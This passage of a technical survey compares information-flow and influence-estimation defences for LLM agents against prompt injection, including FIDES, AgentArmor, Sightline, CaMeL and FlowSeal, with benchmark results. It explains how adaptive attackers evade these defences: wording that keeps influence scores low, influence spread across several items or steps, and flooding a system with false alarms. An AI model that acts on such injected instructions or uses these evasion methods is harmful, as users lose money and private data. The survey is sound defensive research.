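| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 missed | 25 missed |
| Control influence | 40 | 3 missed | 23 missed |
| Other flows of content | 88 | 1 missed | 33 missed |
| No flow, ordinary cases | 180 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| No flow, but the same topic | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |
| No flow, and the model could know the answer | 6 | 1 false alarm | 3 false alarms |

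NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the baseline.

The baseline was unusually weak. It flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which suggests that it wasn't working properly there. A program that flagged every scenario would have scored 0.667, and conservative propagation with complete labels would have found every flow. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about FIDES as its developers designed it.

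NeuroTaint's precision also depends on the mix of scenarios. It raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output was on the same topic as an untrusted source but didn't come from it. If 100 of the 200 harmless scenarios had been like this, only about 65% of its alarms would have been correct. Such scenarios may be common in practice, because an agent that researches a subject reads many pages on the same topic.

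The main test used GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the intended flows. This is partly because the stronger model sometimes ignored the malicious text, while the labels include every flow a scenario was designed to produce, whether or not it occurred in the run.

### AgentArmor's dependency graphs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, apply the same idea while the agent is still running. Before each tool call, AgentArmor turns the trace so far into three graphs borrowed from program analysis:

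- The control-flow graph shows the order of events and which earlier text led the agent to choose each tool.
- The data-flow graph shows what went into and came out of each tool, and which earlier text supplied each argument.
- The program dependency graph combines the dependencies from the other two.

The trace records the order of events and the links between a tool, its arguments and its result. A registry adds effects that the trace doesn't show, such as the folder a tool creates when it copies a code repository. A language model infers the remaining links, which connect prompts and earlier tool results to the choice of tool and to each argument. These inferred links are the ones needed to tell whether untrusted text influenced a call.

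AgentArmor then assigns each node in the graph a low, medium or high level of integrity and of confidentiality. A node with one incoming link inherits the label of its source, and a node with several gets the join of its sources' labels. AgentArmor uses type rules, which state what labels a node may have, to decide whether the call can run.

In one example, a user asks an agent to find emails from Alex, and one of them contains an instruction to send Alex $10. The model links the payment tool, the recipient and the amount to the email. All three get low integrity, so AgentArmor stops the payment.

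### What a missing link costs

Suppose the stranger's email in the rent example has changed the account number. If AgentArmor's model links that number only to the trusted contact entry, the number inherits a trusted label. The rules are then applied correctly to a wrong graph, so the payment is approved and the attacker gets the money. The opposite error, linking the number to an email that hadn't influenced it, would only have blocked a legitimate payment.

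AgentArmor has no second safeguard here because it runs the call that the agent wrote after reading the email. RTBAS also relies on a judge, but before the agent writes the call, it masks the regions that the chosen label rules out. A program could catch this mistake by checking whether the account number appears in the contact entry, but it has no equally simple way to check why the agent chose a tool.

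In the main comparison on AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the success rate of injections from 41% to 3%, while the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 73% to 72%. Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentArmor, trace most of the remaining failures to tasks where the user told the agent to follow a document's instructions. AgentArmor can allow or forbid this, and forbidding it stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless tasks.

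These results don't show how often the model misses a link when an attacker is trying to cause a miss. Wang and colleagues write at one point that AgentArmor is insensitive to attacks designed around it. But in their comparison of methods, they rate a language-model judge as unable to withstand such attacks, and they acknowledge that its mistakes leave room for an attacker.

Building the graph is also slow, taking about 70% of a 20.9-second run, while applying the type rules took 5%.

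### Summaries of model calls in ordinary programs

Tools that scan source code for security flaws follow data from variable to variable, but they lose track of it at a call to a language model because no code describes how the model turns its prompt into an output. The program builds the prompt by inserting values into placeholders in a template. A data-flow summary fills the gap by listing which of those values the output uses.

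Xu and colleagues' taxonomy study produces such summaries by classifying what the model did with each input. They took prompts with placeholders from open-source Python programs, used a model to fill in plausible values, and ran the prompts, which gave 8,119 pairs of placeholders and outputs. Their 25 labels cover outcomes such as copying, paraphrasing, translating, and reducing a text to a yes or no. Four of the labels mean the output didn't use the input: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused the request. The summary drops an input only if all its labels are among these four, which was true of 7% of the pairs.

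Three language models from different companies assigned the labels by majority vote, after seeing each other's reasons. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.77, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues call the summaries sound relative to this labelling, meaning that the summaries miss no flow as long as the models never label a used input as unused. Agreement doesn't guarantee this, because all three models may make the same mistake.

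In a test on 353 pairs of inputs and dangerous operations, such as running a shell command, the method reached an F1 score of 81.7%. Treating every input as dangerous scored 47.5%, and the best model that judged the whole path at once scored 62.8%. The new labels probably account for only part of this gain. With the best-scoring model, the method cleared about 204 of the 243 harmless pairs. The published counts suggest that the four unused labels could have cleared at most about 40 of these, so a second model, which checked whether the output could reach the operation in the code, must have cleared the rest.

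Human reviewers found that an attacker's text could still reach the dangerous operation in four of the 30 pairs labelled as ignored. The label describes what the model did with one ordinary value, whereas the reviewers considered any value an attacker might choose.

The labels are safer to use for program slicing, which finds the code that could have affected a particular result. A wrong label may lead a developer to overlook a line of code, but it won't cause a payment to be sent. The labels shortened slices by an average of 23% in the 14 files where they removed anything, but by only 1.1% across all 295 files.

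### How Sightline reads a call

Xu and colleagues later built on the taxonomy study with Sightline, which replaces the three labellers with one pass of an open model over the recorded prompt and output. Sightline measures the attention from the output to each input in every attention head. A simple classifier, trained on examples labelled by language models, then predicts which inputs were used to produce the output. In one case, the output attended to both a user's query and a delimiter (a marker separating parts of the prompt), but the classifier scored the query at +5.7 and the delimiter at −6.7.

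Sightline learns from labels for whether the output used the input, whereas AT2 learns from the effects of removing inputs, so Sightline can avoid some weaknesses of removal. When an input appeared in three copies, Sightline still ranked it above unrelated text at least 99% of the time. It also did better than GIF when the model was very confident.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention. This result doesn't provide a safe threshold, because an input with almost no attention can still decide the output, so they choose the threshold statistically.

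### What calibration promises

Calibration sets the threshold so that the method misses no more than a chosen share of the inputs that the output really used. The developer needs a set of labelled programs, grouped so that copies of the same repository count as one family. From each family, the method picks one call at random and then one input that the call used. With n families and a permitted miss rate of α, it computes

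k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and sets the threshold at the kth lowest score. With 999 families and a miss rate of 1%, k is 10, so Sightline drops any input that scores below the tenth-lowest example.

If a new family comes from the same distribution as the other 999, the score of its used input is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. Sightline wrongly drops that input if its score is one of the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. With fewer than 99 families, k is 0 and Sightline can't drop any inputs at a 1% error rate.

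This procedure, known as conformal prediction, works with any score, but a better score removes more unused inputs at the same miss rate. On four models, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unused inputs while missing about 1% of the used ones. The best competing method for each model removed 22–38%. When the calibration data came from a different collection of programs, Sightline removed 44–60% and the miss rate stayed near 1%.

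The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new program with any of the calibration programs would not change the statistics. A developer who calibrates on short classification prompts and then deploys an agent that reads long emails has no reason to expect a 1% miss rate.

Even when the assumption holds, the 1% is an average, and the miss rate for some types of call can be much higher. In a separate test with a permitted miss rate of 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of the used inputs in the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident. Calibrating each fifth separately corrected this.

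The guarantee also applies only to individual calls. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with one used input and an independent 1% chance of missing it, the chance of losing at least one label is about 18%. Later steps then treat the affected data as less restricted than it is.

The miss rate is measured against labels produced by language models. If the labels omit an input that affected the output, Sightline's failure to detect that dependency doesn't count as a miss.

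### Calibration against an attacker

The promise holds only for emails drawn at random from the calibration distribution, and an attacker can instead look for wording that changes the payment but gets a low score. Even without such a search, an attacker who sent 300 injections that affected the output, each with an independent 1% chance of being missed, would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the threshold.

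Xu and colleagues report encouraging results on AgentDojo, where they replayed 120 tool-call steps from a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, with the permitted miss rate set to 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38% for *AttnTrace* and at most 16% for the other six methods. It let none of the 34 malicious calls pass a check for untrusted labels.

But nobody had written these injections to evade Sightline. Even for attacks of the same kind, 34 cases without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%. A developer could add evasive injections to the calibration data, but the guarantee would then extend only to attacks like those, and an attacker could look for others.

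### Auditing and enforcement

An audit can tolerate these errors better than an enforcement system can. NeuroTaint missed 13 of TaintBench's 200 flows. An investigator who would otherwise have to read every trace by hand could still find it very useful, and could recheck suspicious runs with lower thresholds or by actually rerunning the agent. If a system used the same tool to approve payments, an attacker could keep sending emails until one got through, and a later audit might come too late to recover the money.

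False alarms are also less disruptive in an audit, because someone can review them afterwards without interrupting the user. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows.

An enforcement system can still use an inferred map if a missing link can't make a label more permissive. It could check calls against the conservative label and use the map to show the user which email probably supplied the account number in a blocked payment. It could also use Sightline's result to choose which regions to keep before regenerating the call.

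An audit depends on an accurate log. The survey by Wang and colleagues found that published descriptions of these tracing systems report no protection against later tampering with the trace. A person under investigation who controls the log could delete the record of the email before the audit begins.

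## What happens when the influence estimate is wrong or manipulated?

An influence estimator can miss an input that affected the output, or report influence that did not exist. After a miss, the agent may send money to an attacker or merely give a worse answer, depending on how the system uses the estimate. False reports of influence mostly lead to blocked work and needless questions for the user.

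### What each error costs

| Error | Relabelling only | Regeneration | Allow-or-block test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed influence | The attacker's payment goes out marked as trusted | The agent writes a new payment without the email, possibly to an outdated account | The attacker's payment goes out |
| False influence | The program blocks a correct payment or asks the user | The email stays in the context, and the program blocks the payment or asks the user | The defence blocks the payment, ends the task or cleans the email |

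Suppose the stranger's email has persuaded the agent to pay the rent into account 7731, and the estimator misses this. A system that only relabels leaves the payment unchanged but removes its untrusted label, so the sink accepts the payment. The error also affects later steps. If the agent saves 7731 as the landlord's account, the new contact entry gets a trusted label too.

With regeneration, the program deletes the email and the agent pays the saved account. The estimator's mistake does no harm if the email was a fraud, but if the landlord really had changed banks, the rent goes to the old account. The label is correct in both cases, although the choice of label can still leak information.

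If an allow-or-block test, such as MELON or AttriGuard, misses the email's influence, the payment to 7731 runs. The test records no label, so the next payment to 7731 gets a new test, which may also miss the influence.

Suppose the email only advertises garden furniture, but the estimator wrongly flags it as having influenced the payment. Under relabelling only, the correct payment keeps its untrusted label, so the program blocks it or asks the user. Regeneration has the same result, except that the model may write the payment again with the advertisement still in its context. Among the allow-or-block defences, MELON ends the whole task after a false alarm, but the others let the agent continue, so it may still pay the rent.

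### How misses build up

Under relabelling only, a single miss can remove a label for good. Suppose the agent summarises the email, copies the account number from the summary into a note, uses the note to make a list of bills, drafts a payment from the list and then sends it. Each step reads only the output of the previous one. If the estimator keeps the untrusted label with probability 0.95 at each step, the label survives all five with probability

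0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

In the other 23% of cases, the payment is marked as trusted even though its account number came from a stranger. Later steps can't correct the mistake, because even a perfect estimator would only find that the payment depends on a list marked as trusted.

A 5% miss rate is realistic even without an attacker, since Siddiqui et al.'s label search wrongly dropped the untrusted label in one or two of the 20 agent conversations that needed it.

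An attacker can also try more than once. If each of 20 emails has an independent 5% chance of getting past the estimator, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Both calculations assume independent errors for illustration. In the five-step chain, errors may have a common cause, such as a phrasing that the estimator always overlooks. They would then tend to occur together, making the label more likely to survive. If the estimator missed either every step or none, the label would survive with probability 0.95. If errors instead tended to occur in separate runs, the probability would change little, because even if no two misses occurred in the same run, it would be 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75.

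The 64% figure for repeated attacks is much less certain. Twenty copies of the same email might all succeed or all fail, which would leave the attacker with a 5% chance. But an attacker who can see which emails failed and change the next one accordingly may do much better than 64%.

Regeneration prevents these errors from building up because each label describes what the model was allowed to read. If the initial labels are correct, later labels will be too, no matter how often the estimator is wrong.

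Zhang and colleagues found that allow-or-block tests also do worse on long tasks. They tried 96 attacks on tasks involving 3 to 24 documents or other items. The injections took effect late, passed through the agent's saved memory or were spread over several items. AgentSentry had stopped every standard attack but let 11 of these succeed, and its protection weakened as the tasks got longer. CausalArmor let 37 succeed and AttriGuard let 71. MELON limited the number to 32, but only by withholding messages that the user had asked the agent to send.

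### Why estimators are exposed

Conservative propagation computes the output's label from the input labels alone, so nothing an attacker writes in an email can change that label. An influence estimator has to process the email itself, so an attacker may be able to manipulate the estimate through the email's wording.

RTBAS's judge model reads the whole context, including any text from an attacker. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the judge, especially since RTBAS used GPT-4o for both in its tests.

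AttriGuard limits its judge's exposure to manipulation by showing it only the user's task, the proposed call and the calls from the rerun, although these can still contain an attacker's words. The model that rewrites tool results lacks this protection because it must read them. When He and colleagues used a program to search for attacks on AttriGuard, some of the text it produced contained instructions aimed at these supporting models. None of those attempts succeeded, which the researchers attribute to the models' short contexts and specialised prompts.

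Estimators that score regions separately can miss influence that is spread across several. If the user's request scores 0.30 and three untrusted emails score 0.20 each, CausalArmor at its default setting flags none of the emails, although together they may have more influence than the request.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal attacker could do this. They argue that it is difficult in ordinary language, because an attack usually needs one passage that turns the earlier preparation into a command, and that passage gets a high score. They saw this pattern in their AgentDojo cases. They suggest scoring groups of regions in future work. Label search already avoids the problem for text that is still in the context under its correct label, because it removes all untrusted text at once.

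Attackers can also spread influence over time. In half of the long tasks tested by Zhang and colleagues, the agent sent its message to the right person, but the message included data from files that the user had not asked it to read. No single step looked clearly wrong. AgentSentry caught most of these attacks because one of its rules checks for a trend over several steps. Without that rule, the number of successful attacks rose from 7 to 43 out of 48.

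Averaging influence scores over tokens can also hide a changed digit in an account number. An attacker only has to keep the email's influence score below the threshold.

Knowing which model computes the scores also helps an attacker, who can then test their text on a copy. Kim and colleagues advise developers to keep that model secret or change it regularly. Secrecy may offer only limited protection, however. Kim and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.94 between leave-one-out scores from models that differ tenfold in size. This agreement lets a developer use a small model for scoring, but it also suggests that an attacker could practise on a different model.

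### Tests with an attacker who adapts

Standard injections don't measure this exposure, because nobody wrote them to fool a particular estimator. An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to what the agent or its defence does. The published tests gave attackers very different powers:

| Defence and agent model | Who ran the test | What the attacker could do | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
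| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its developers | Know the defence, see its decisions and try 200 times per case | 0% with standard injections, 6.6% with adapted ones |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | Its developers | The same | 0% with standard injections, 9.8% with adapted ones |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard's developers | The same | 0% with standard injections, 82.0% with adapted ones |
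| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | Its developers | Read the conversation and rewrite the data the agent looks up | 88.9% without the defence, 3.7% with it |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | Its developers | Use 36 attacks aimed at particular parts of the defence | 19 of 36 without the defence, 2 of those 19 with it |

He and colleagues gave their attacker the most information, namely a description of the defence and a report of which calls the defence had blocked. The attacker was a language model that repeatedly rewrote the most promising injections for each of 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases.

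MELON failed in 50 of the 61 cases with a limit of 200 attempts, and in 55 (90%) when He and colleagues raised the limit to 500. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attack should have succeeded in almost 99% of cases at the higher limit. Some cases were evidently much harder to attack than others, so assuming equal chances would have overstated the risk here.

AttriGuard failed in four cases on Gemini at both limits. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be from about 2% to 16%. These tests used a stricter version of AttriGuard than He and colleagues' main tests, with the optional third rewriting step switched on. In a separate test with GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter version completed 67.6% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% for the usual one.

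All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. An agent may reasonably open a web page to find more information for the user, so the injection only had to mention the site, without a command that the rewriting could remove. AttriGuard's failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the attacker's goals could look like part of the user's task.

The comparison with MELON comes from a team with its own defence to promote. But the team ran the same search program against both defences on the same cases, and the gap of 82% to 7% is too large to be due to chance.

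Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which a language model plays the attacker. The agent handled 115 customer service tasks for an online shop, while the attacker followed the conversation and changed the product catalogue in response. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate to 3.7%, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. With PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 55.1% of harmless tasks.

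This attacker adapted to the conversation, but Kim and colleagues don't describe it as knowing about CausalArmor or trying to keep its scores low. The same is true of two new injection styles they added to AgentDojo. Gemini 3 Pro designed these after seeing where the standard style failed. One raised attack success against an undefended Claude 4 Sonnet from 2.3% to 19.0%, and CausalArmor reduced this to 0.5%. These results are good evidence that CausalArmor can handle unfamiliar injections, but weaker evidence that it can withstand an attacker who studies its scoring.

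Zhang and colleagues aimed their attacks at AgentSentry's weak points, but they wrote a fixed set and did not search for improvements. Of the 36 attacks, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and two of those 19 (10.5%) got past AgentSentry. The 95% confidence interval is 1.3% to 33.1%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the attacks were variations on a few originals.

AgentSentry missed two of the five working attacks that used false facts and none of the other 14. Both attacks it missed supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact.

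Six of the 36 attacks disguised their instructions to avoid AgentSentry's probe. In three of these, the disguise weakened the instructions so much that even the undefended agent ignored them. An attacker may therefore have to give up some control over the agent to look harmless to the estimator.

AgentSentry also intervened in 6 of 36 harmless tasks built to resemble these attacks, compared with 4 of 97 in the standard test with the same model.

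For the other estimators, the main results measure ordinary mistakes, because nobody had tailored the text to deceive the estimators. RTBAS and Sightline were tested on AgentDojo's standard injections, Štorek and colleagues evaluated GIF on recorded benchmark runs, and Siddiqui and colleagues used question sets and conversations without an attacker. The lack of tests against deliberate deception matters least for RTBAS and label search, since both regenerate the output. A system that relabelled outputs according to GIF or Sightline scores would need to resist such deception.

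### When everything looks relevant

An attacker who can't get a payment marked as trusted may still be able to stop it. Siddiqui and colleagues call this a "degradation of service attack". If a distracting email gets the model to include something in its answer that only the email contains, the model is no longer likely to produce that answer from the trusted documents alone. Their search then keeps the untrusted label, even though the trusted documents were enough to answer the user's question.

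In a labelling system, the worst error an estimator can make is to mark every input as influential, which gives the output the same label as conservative propagation. Under conservative propagation, any email in the context has this effect, so an attacker doesn't need to fool anything. Influence estimation therefore doesn't create the weakness, but an attacker can remove its benefit.

The attacker can also waste computing time. Kim and colleagues note that if many steps look suspicious, CausalArmor takes nearly as much computing time as a system that cleans everything. An attacker who controls the data can also stop the work without affecting the estimator. In DoomArena, the attacker could delete information that the task required, which made the user's original goal practically impossible to reach with any defence.

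Allow-or-block tests have no comparable limit. False alarms can disrupt long tasks even without an attacker, because every legitimate call has to pass. If each call has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a task with 18 calls has about a 30% chance of at least one. He and colleagues saw this problem in AgentDojo's travel setting, where some tasks need up to 18 calls. AttriGuard reduced the share of harmless travel tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed by about 20%. He and colleagues suggest asking the user about suspicious calls instead of blocking them.

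### Whether users keep reading the requests

Asking the user leaves the final decision to someone who may have stopped reading the requests, as Zhong and colleagues warn. False alarms could then benefit an attacker by slowing the user down and making the user less likely to notice a payment to the wrong account.

Confirmation fatigue could make an imperfect estimator safer than conservative propagation. Suppose conservative propagation requires confirmation for every payment, and the user catches 60% of the fraudulent ones. A system that only relabels might miss 5% of frauds but require confirmation so rarely that the user catches 90% of the rest. It would stop about 86% of frauds (0.95 × 0.90). With regeneration, the agent would rewrite the missed payments without the fraudulent email, so they would usually do no harm either, and the total would be about 91%. An attacker who made every email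 look relevant would bring back constant confirmation requests and reduce the figure to 60%.

These percentages are invented, and the comparison depends on how quickly real users stop paying attention. The tests of RTBAS can't settle this because they covered only users who refuse or approve every request, and the protection depends on users who can tell good requests from bad.

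## When can an agent avoid estimating influence?

An agent doesn't need an influence estimate if ordinary code controls what its model reads, because that code can track which inputs could have affected each output. This works well when the agent can choose its next step without seeing the untrusted or private text, and badly when the choice depends on what that text says.

### Retrieving only what the label permits

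If an output's label is known in advance, the program can limit retrieval to data that the label permits. Costa and colleagues describe a suitable confidentiality label, the set of people allowed to read the data. The join of two such labels is the overlap between the sets. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. An agent writing to Ben and Carla can therefore use both documents. If it is also writing to Dev, the program has to leave out the first.

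The program has to search only the permitted documents, so that forbidden ones can't affect the ranking. In many sessions, however, nobody knows in advance which label will apply, because the same conversation may lead to a private note, a public post and a payment.

### Hiding text behind variables

Costa and colleagues' FIDES hides text from the planner's model in such sessions. When a tool returns a result, the program compares each field's label with the context's label. If adding the field would make the context's label more restrictive, the program stores the field in memory and shows the model only a variable name. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and the program substitutes the real value before the call runs.

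The choice of tool gets the context's label, while each argument has its own label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient for a message but accept an untrusted message body.

Some tasks require a model to understand the hidden text. For these, the planner can send the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The program stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read. An agent can send someone a summary of three emails that its planner never saw. An injection in one of the emails could still spoil the summary, but it could not make the planner call another tool.

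The rent payment would go as follows, assuming that the user's request states the amount:

| Step | What the planner's model reads | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks the inbox | The name *email_1* | (trusted, public) |
| The user asks for the payment | The request | (trusted, public) |
| The agent looks up the contact | The name *account_1* | (trusted, public) |
| The agent requests a payment to *account_1* | Nothing new | (trusted, public) |

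The program then replaces *account_1* with the account number, so the payment's label is

(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (trusted, private).

The bank's payment tool accepts this label. The calculation doesn't include the email's label, because the model didn't read the email and the call doesn't use *email_1*. The agent would have made the same payment even if the email had contained details of a new bank account. Under conservative propagation, the payment in the same session was blocked.

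On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, hiding text recovered some of the tasks that conservative labels had blocked:

| Setting | No policy checks | Conservative labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |

FIDES did worse in the travel setting, where conservative labels had not reduced task completion and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES's completion rate there rose to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

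No policy-violating attack succeeded against FIDES when the policy checks were on, but 21 succeeded when they were off. The planner can request the contents of a hidden variable, so hiding text does not replace the check at the sink.

The labels also have to be correct. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues had labelled transaction amounts as trusted because no attack in the benchmark used them. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without revealing any untrusted text. Outside the benchmark, a stranger can choose the amount of a transfer they send, so this label could let them trigger the password change.

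*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to agents that use a web browser. A shop's page may contain the shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number, so the site's operator has to label each part. SPIDES hides the review and the card number but shows the price. In the tests, the attacker could dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. SPIDES still blocked every attack, and it completed 67–86% of harmless tasks, depending on the model. However, it treats unlabelled parts of a trusted site as trusted and public, which carries the same risk as RTBAS's default.

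### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, released in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Its planning model writes the whole program before it sees any tool results, and a quarantined model interprets untrusted text while the program runs. According to *SPA*, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has rules about which values it accepts.

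SPA also starts with a complete plan, but it checks every label before the first tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: loading a saved result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, showing something to the user, choosing between two branches, and repeating steps for each item in a list. If a step s uses the values x₁ to xₙ, its label is

ℓ(s) = pc ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ).

The program-counter label, pc, starts as the label of the user's request. When the plan reaches a condition, SPA joins the condition's label to pc for every step in both branches.

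In the rent example, the plan is to read the inbox, look up the contact and pay the account. The payment step uses the request and the account number but not the email, so its label is (trusted, private).

Saved results keep their labels. Suppose an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number, and the next day the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner receives only a description of the saved invoice, and the account number is still labeled untrusted when the plan loads it.

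On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, fixing the plan in advance limited attackers to four successes in 949 attempts, even without label checks. Adding the checks stopped those four but reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. When SPA rejected a plan, it was usually because the plan passed untrusted tool results to a tool that required trusted data. Unlike FIDES, SPA applies one requirement to all of a tool's arguments, so an untrusted message body can block a message to a trusted recipient.

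These designs depend on code that tracks every flow, and CaMeL's interpreter missed some. Garby and colleagues address this by proving a theorem about every program in their language, the LLMbda calculus, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Under the theorem, if two runs start with the same trusted data but different untrusted emails, the probabilities of their trusted results can differ only to the extent that the program might fail to finish.

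More precisely, half the sum of the differences between these probabilities is at most the average chance of not finishing. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one email and 4% with the other, the limit is 3%. If it always finishes, the probabilities are identical. The proof, which Garby and colleagues checked in Lean, doesn't assume that the model resists injections. It does require the data sources to be labeled correctly, and the guarantee doesn't cover integrity where a program endorses untrusted data.

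The calculus gives each model reply the label of the whole conversation. A program can avoid label creep by opening a separate conversation for untrusted text, so that the main conversation keeps its more permissive label.

### When the next step depends on the text

Suppose the user instead says, "Pay the rent unless the landlord has emailed to waive it this month." The agent can no longer ignore the inbox. In SPA, the condition depends on an untrusted email, so pc becomes (untrusted, public) and the payment's label becomes

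(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private).

SPA rejects this plan before reading any email, even though the account number comes from the trusted contact entry. An accurate influence estimate would not help if whether the agent paid depended on a landlord's email.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer would be correct whatever the data contained. By their count, 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its office work tasks.

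One way FIDES handles such tasks is to let the planner reveal the email, but the context then becomes untrusted, and the program blocks later payments too. *APPA* (2026) calls agents in this state stranded and proposes a separate, confined space where an agent can inspect untrusted text without changing the label of its main context.

Alternatively, the planner can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, or pick from a fixed list. FIDES can include the type of answer in the label, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting free text. An attacker could then influence whether the agent pays the rent, but not where the money goes. This limited form of endorsement would not be enough if the user asked the agent to pay whatever account the email gives, because the account number would come from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues did not use such restricted answers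 in their AgentDojo tests, because most of the tasks did not need them.

Garby and colleagues let their agent's plans endorse untrusted data before reading it. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75% of harmless banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, but three of them explicitly required the agent to act on an untrusted file. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on.

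Only two of 1,296 attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The agent's plan had endorsed those contents, so the label check could not stop the payment.

### Leaving the judgement until release

Another design keeps conservative labels throughout the session and uses a judge only when data is about to leave. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system built this way. FlowSeal protects private records from outsiders who trick an agent into sharing them, but is not designed to stop prompt injections.

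FlowSeal tracks which protected records the agent has read, and text based on several records inherits the restrictions of all of them. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message and every edit to a shared document. It allows those for approved recipients, blocks those for banned ones, and sends the rest to a checker. The checker is a separate language-model call that receives only the relevant protected records and the proposed output, and it must answer SAFE or BLOCKED.

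This design still estimates influence, because the checker has to decide whether the output was derived from a protected record. But the estimate affects only whether that output can leave and does not change any labels. Shim and colleagues prove that derived text can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checker wrongly returns SAFE, although the proof does not cover how often that happens.

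They tested FlowSeal against three new attacks. One asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. Another gives it a mixture of true and false records and asks it to delete the false ones, so that the records left behind reveal the truth. The third sends the request by email but collects the data in a shared document. The table compares FlowSeal with an existing defence that relies on detailed instructions to the agent:

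| Attack | Private items leaked with instructions | Private items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false records | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the instructions. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they let everything through instead, it completed 79.4%, but the shared-document attack leaked 24.9% of the private items. All recipients in these tests were unknown and nobody answered requests for permission, so the conservative labels were useless without the checker.

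FlowSeal also withheld too much. When the data's owner was willing to let the agent share it, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61–86% for the other defences tested. The checker can also miss paraphrased information, and Shim and colleagues warn that an attacker might split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

A mistake at release usually does less lasting damage than a mistake during propagation. Suppose an agent saves a summary of a private diagnosis. If a system that relies only on relabeling marks the summary as public by mistake, the agent can include it in any later email, search or post without another check. If FlowSeal's checker wrongly approves one email, the diagnosis leaks, but the summary keeps its private label and the checker still examines the next email.

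Judging messages only at release also requires fewer decisions. If a 20-step session sends three messages, an independent 1% error rate gives a 3% chance of wrongly approving one, compared with an 18% chance of losing a label over 20 propagation steps. But every wrong approval sends private data out immediately, while a wrongly relabelled summary may never leave the agent. An attacker can also keep trying to fool the judge, as with an influence estimator.

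### How often the agent has to ask

Task completion rates can make these systems look worse than they are. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that earlier tests counted a defended agent's blocked calls as failures but let the undefended agent act freely. In practice, many agents without labels ask the user before every consequential action, so it is fairer to compare how much each agent can do without asking.

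They measured this in two ways: the total number of approvals needed across all completed tasks, and the share of tasks completed without any approval. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, they found:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Conservative labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The agent with no labels needed approval for every consequential action. Even conservative labels therefore let about a third of these actions run without approval, without reducing the total share of tasks completed. FIDES needed about 61% fewer approvals than the agent with no labels.

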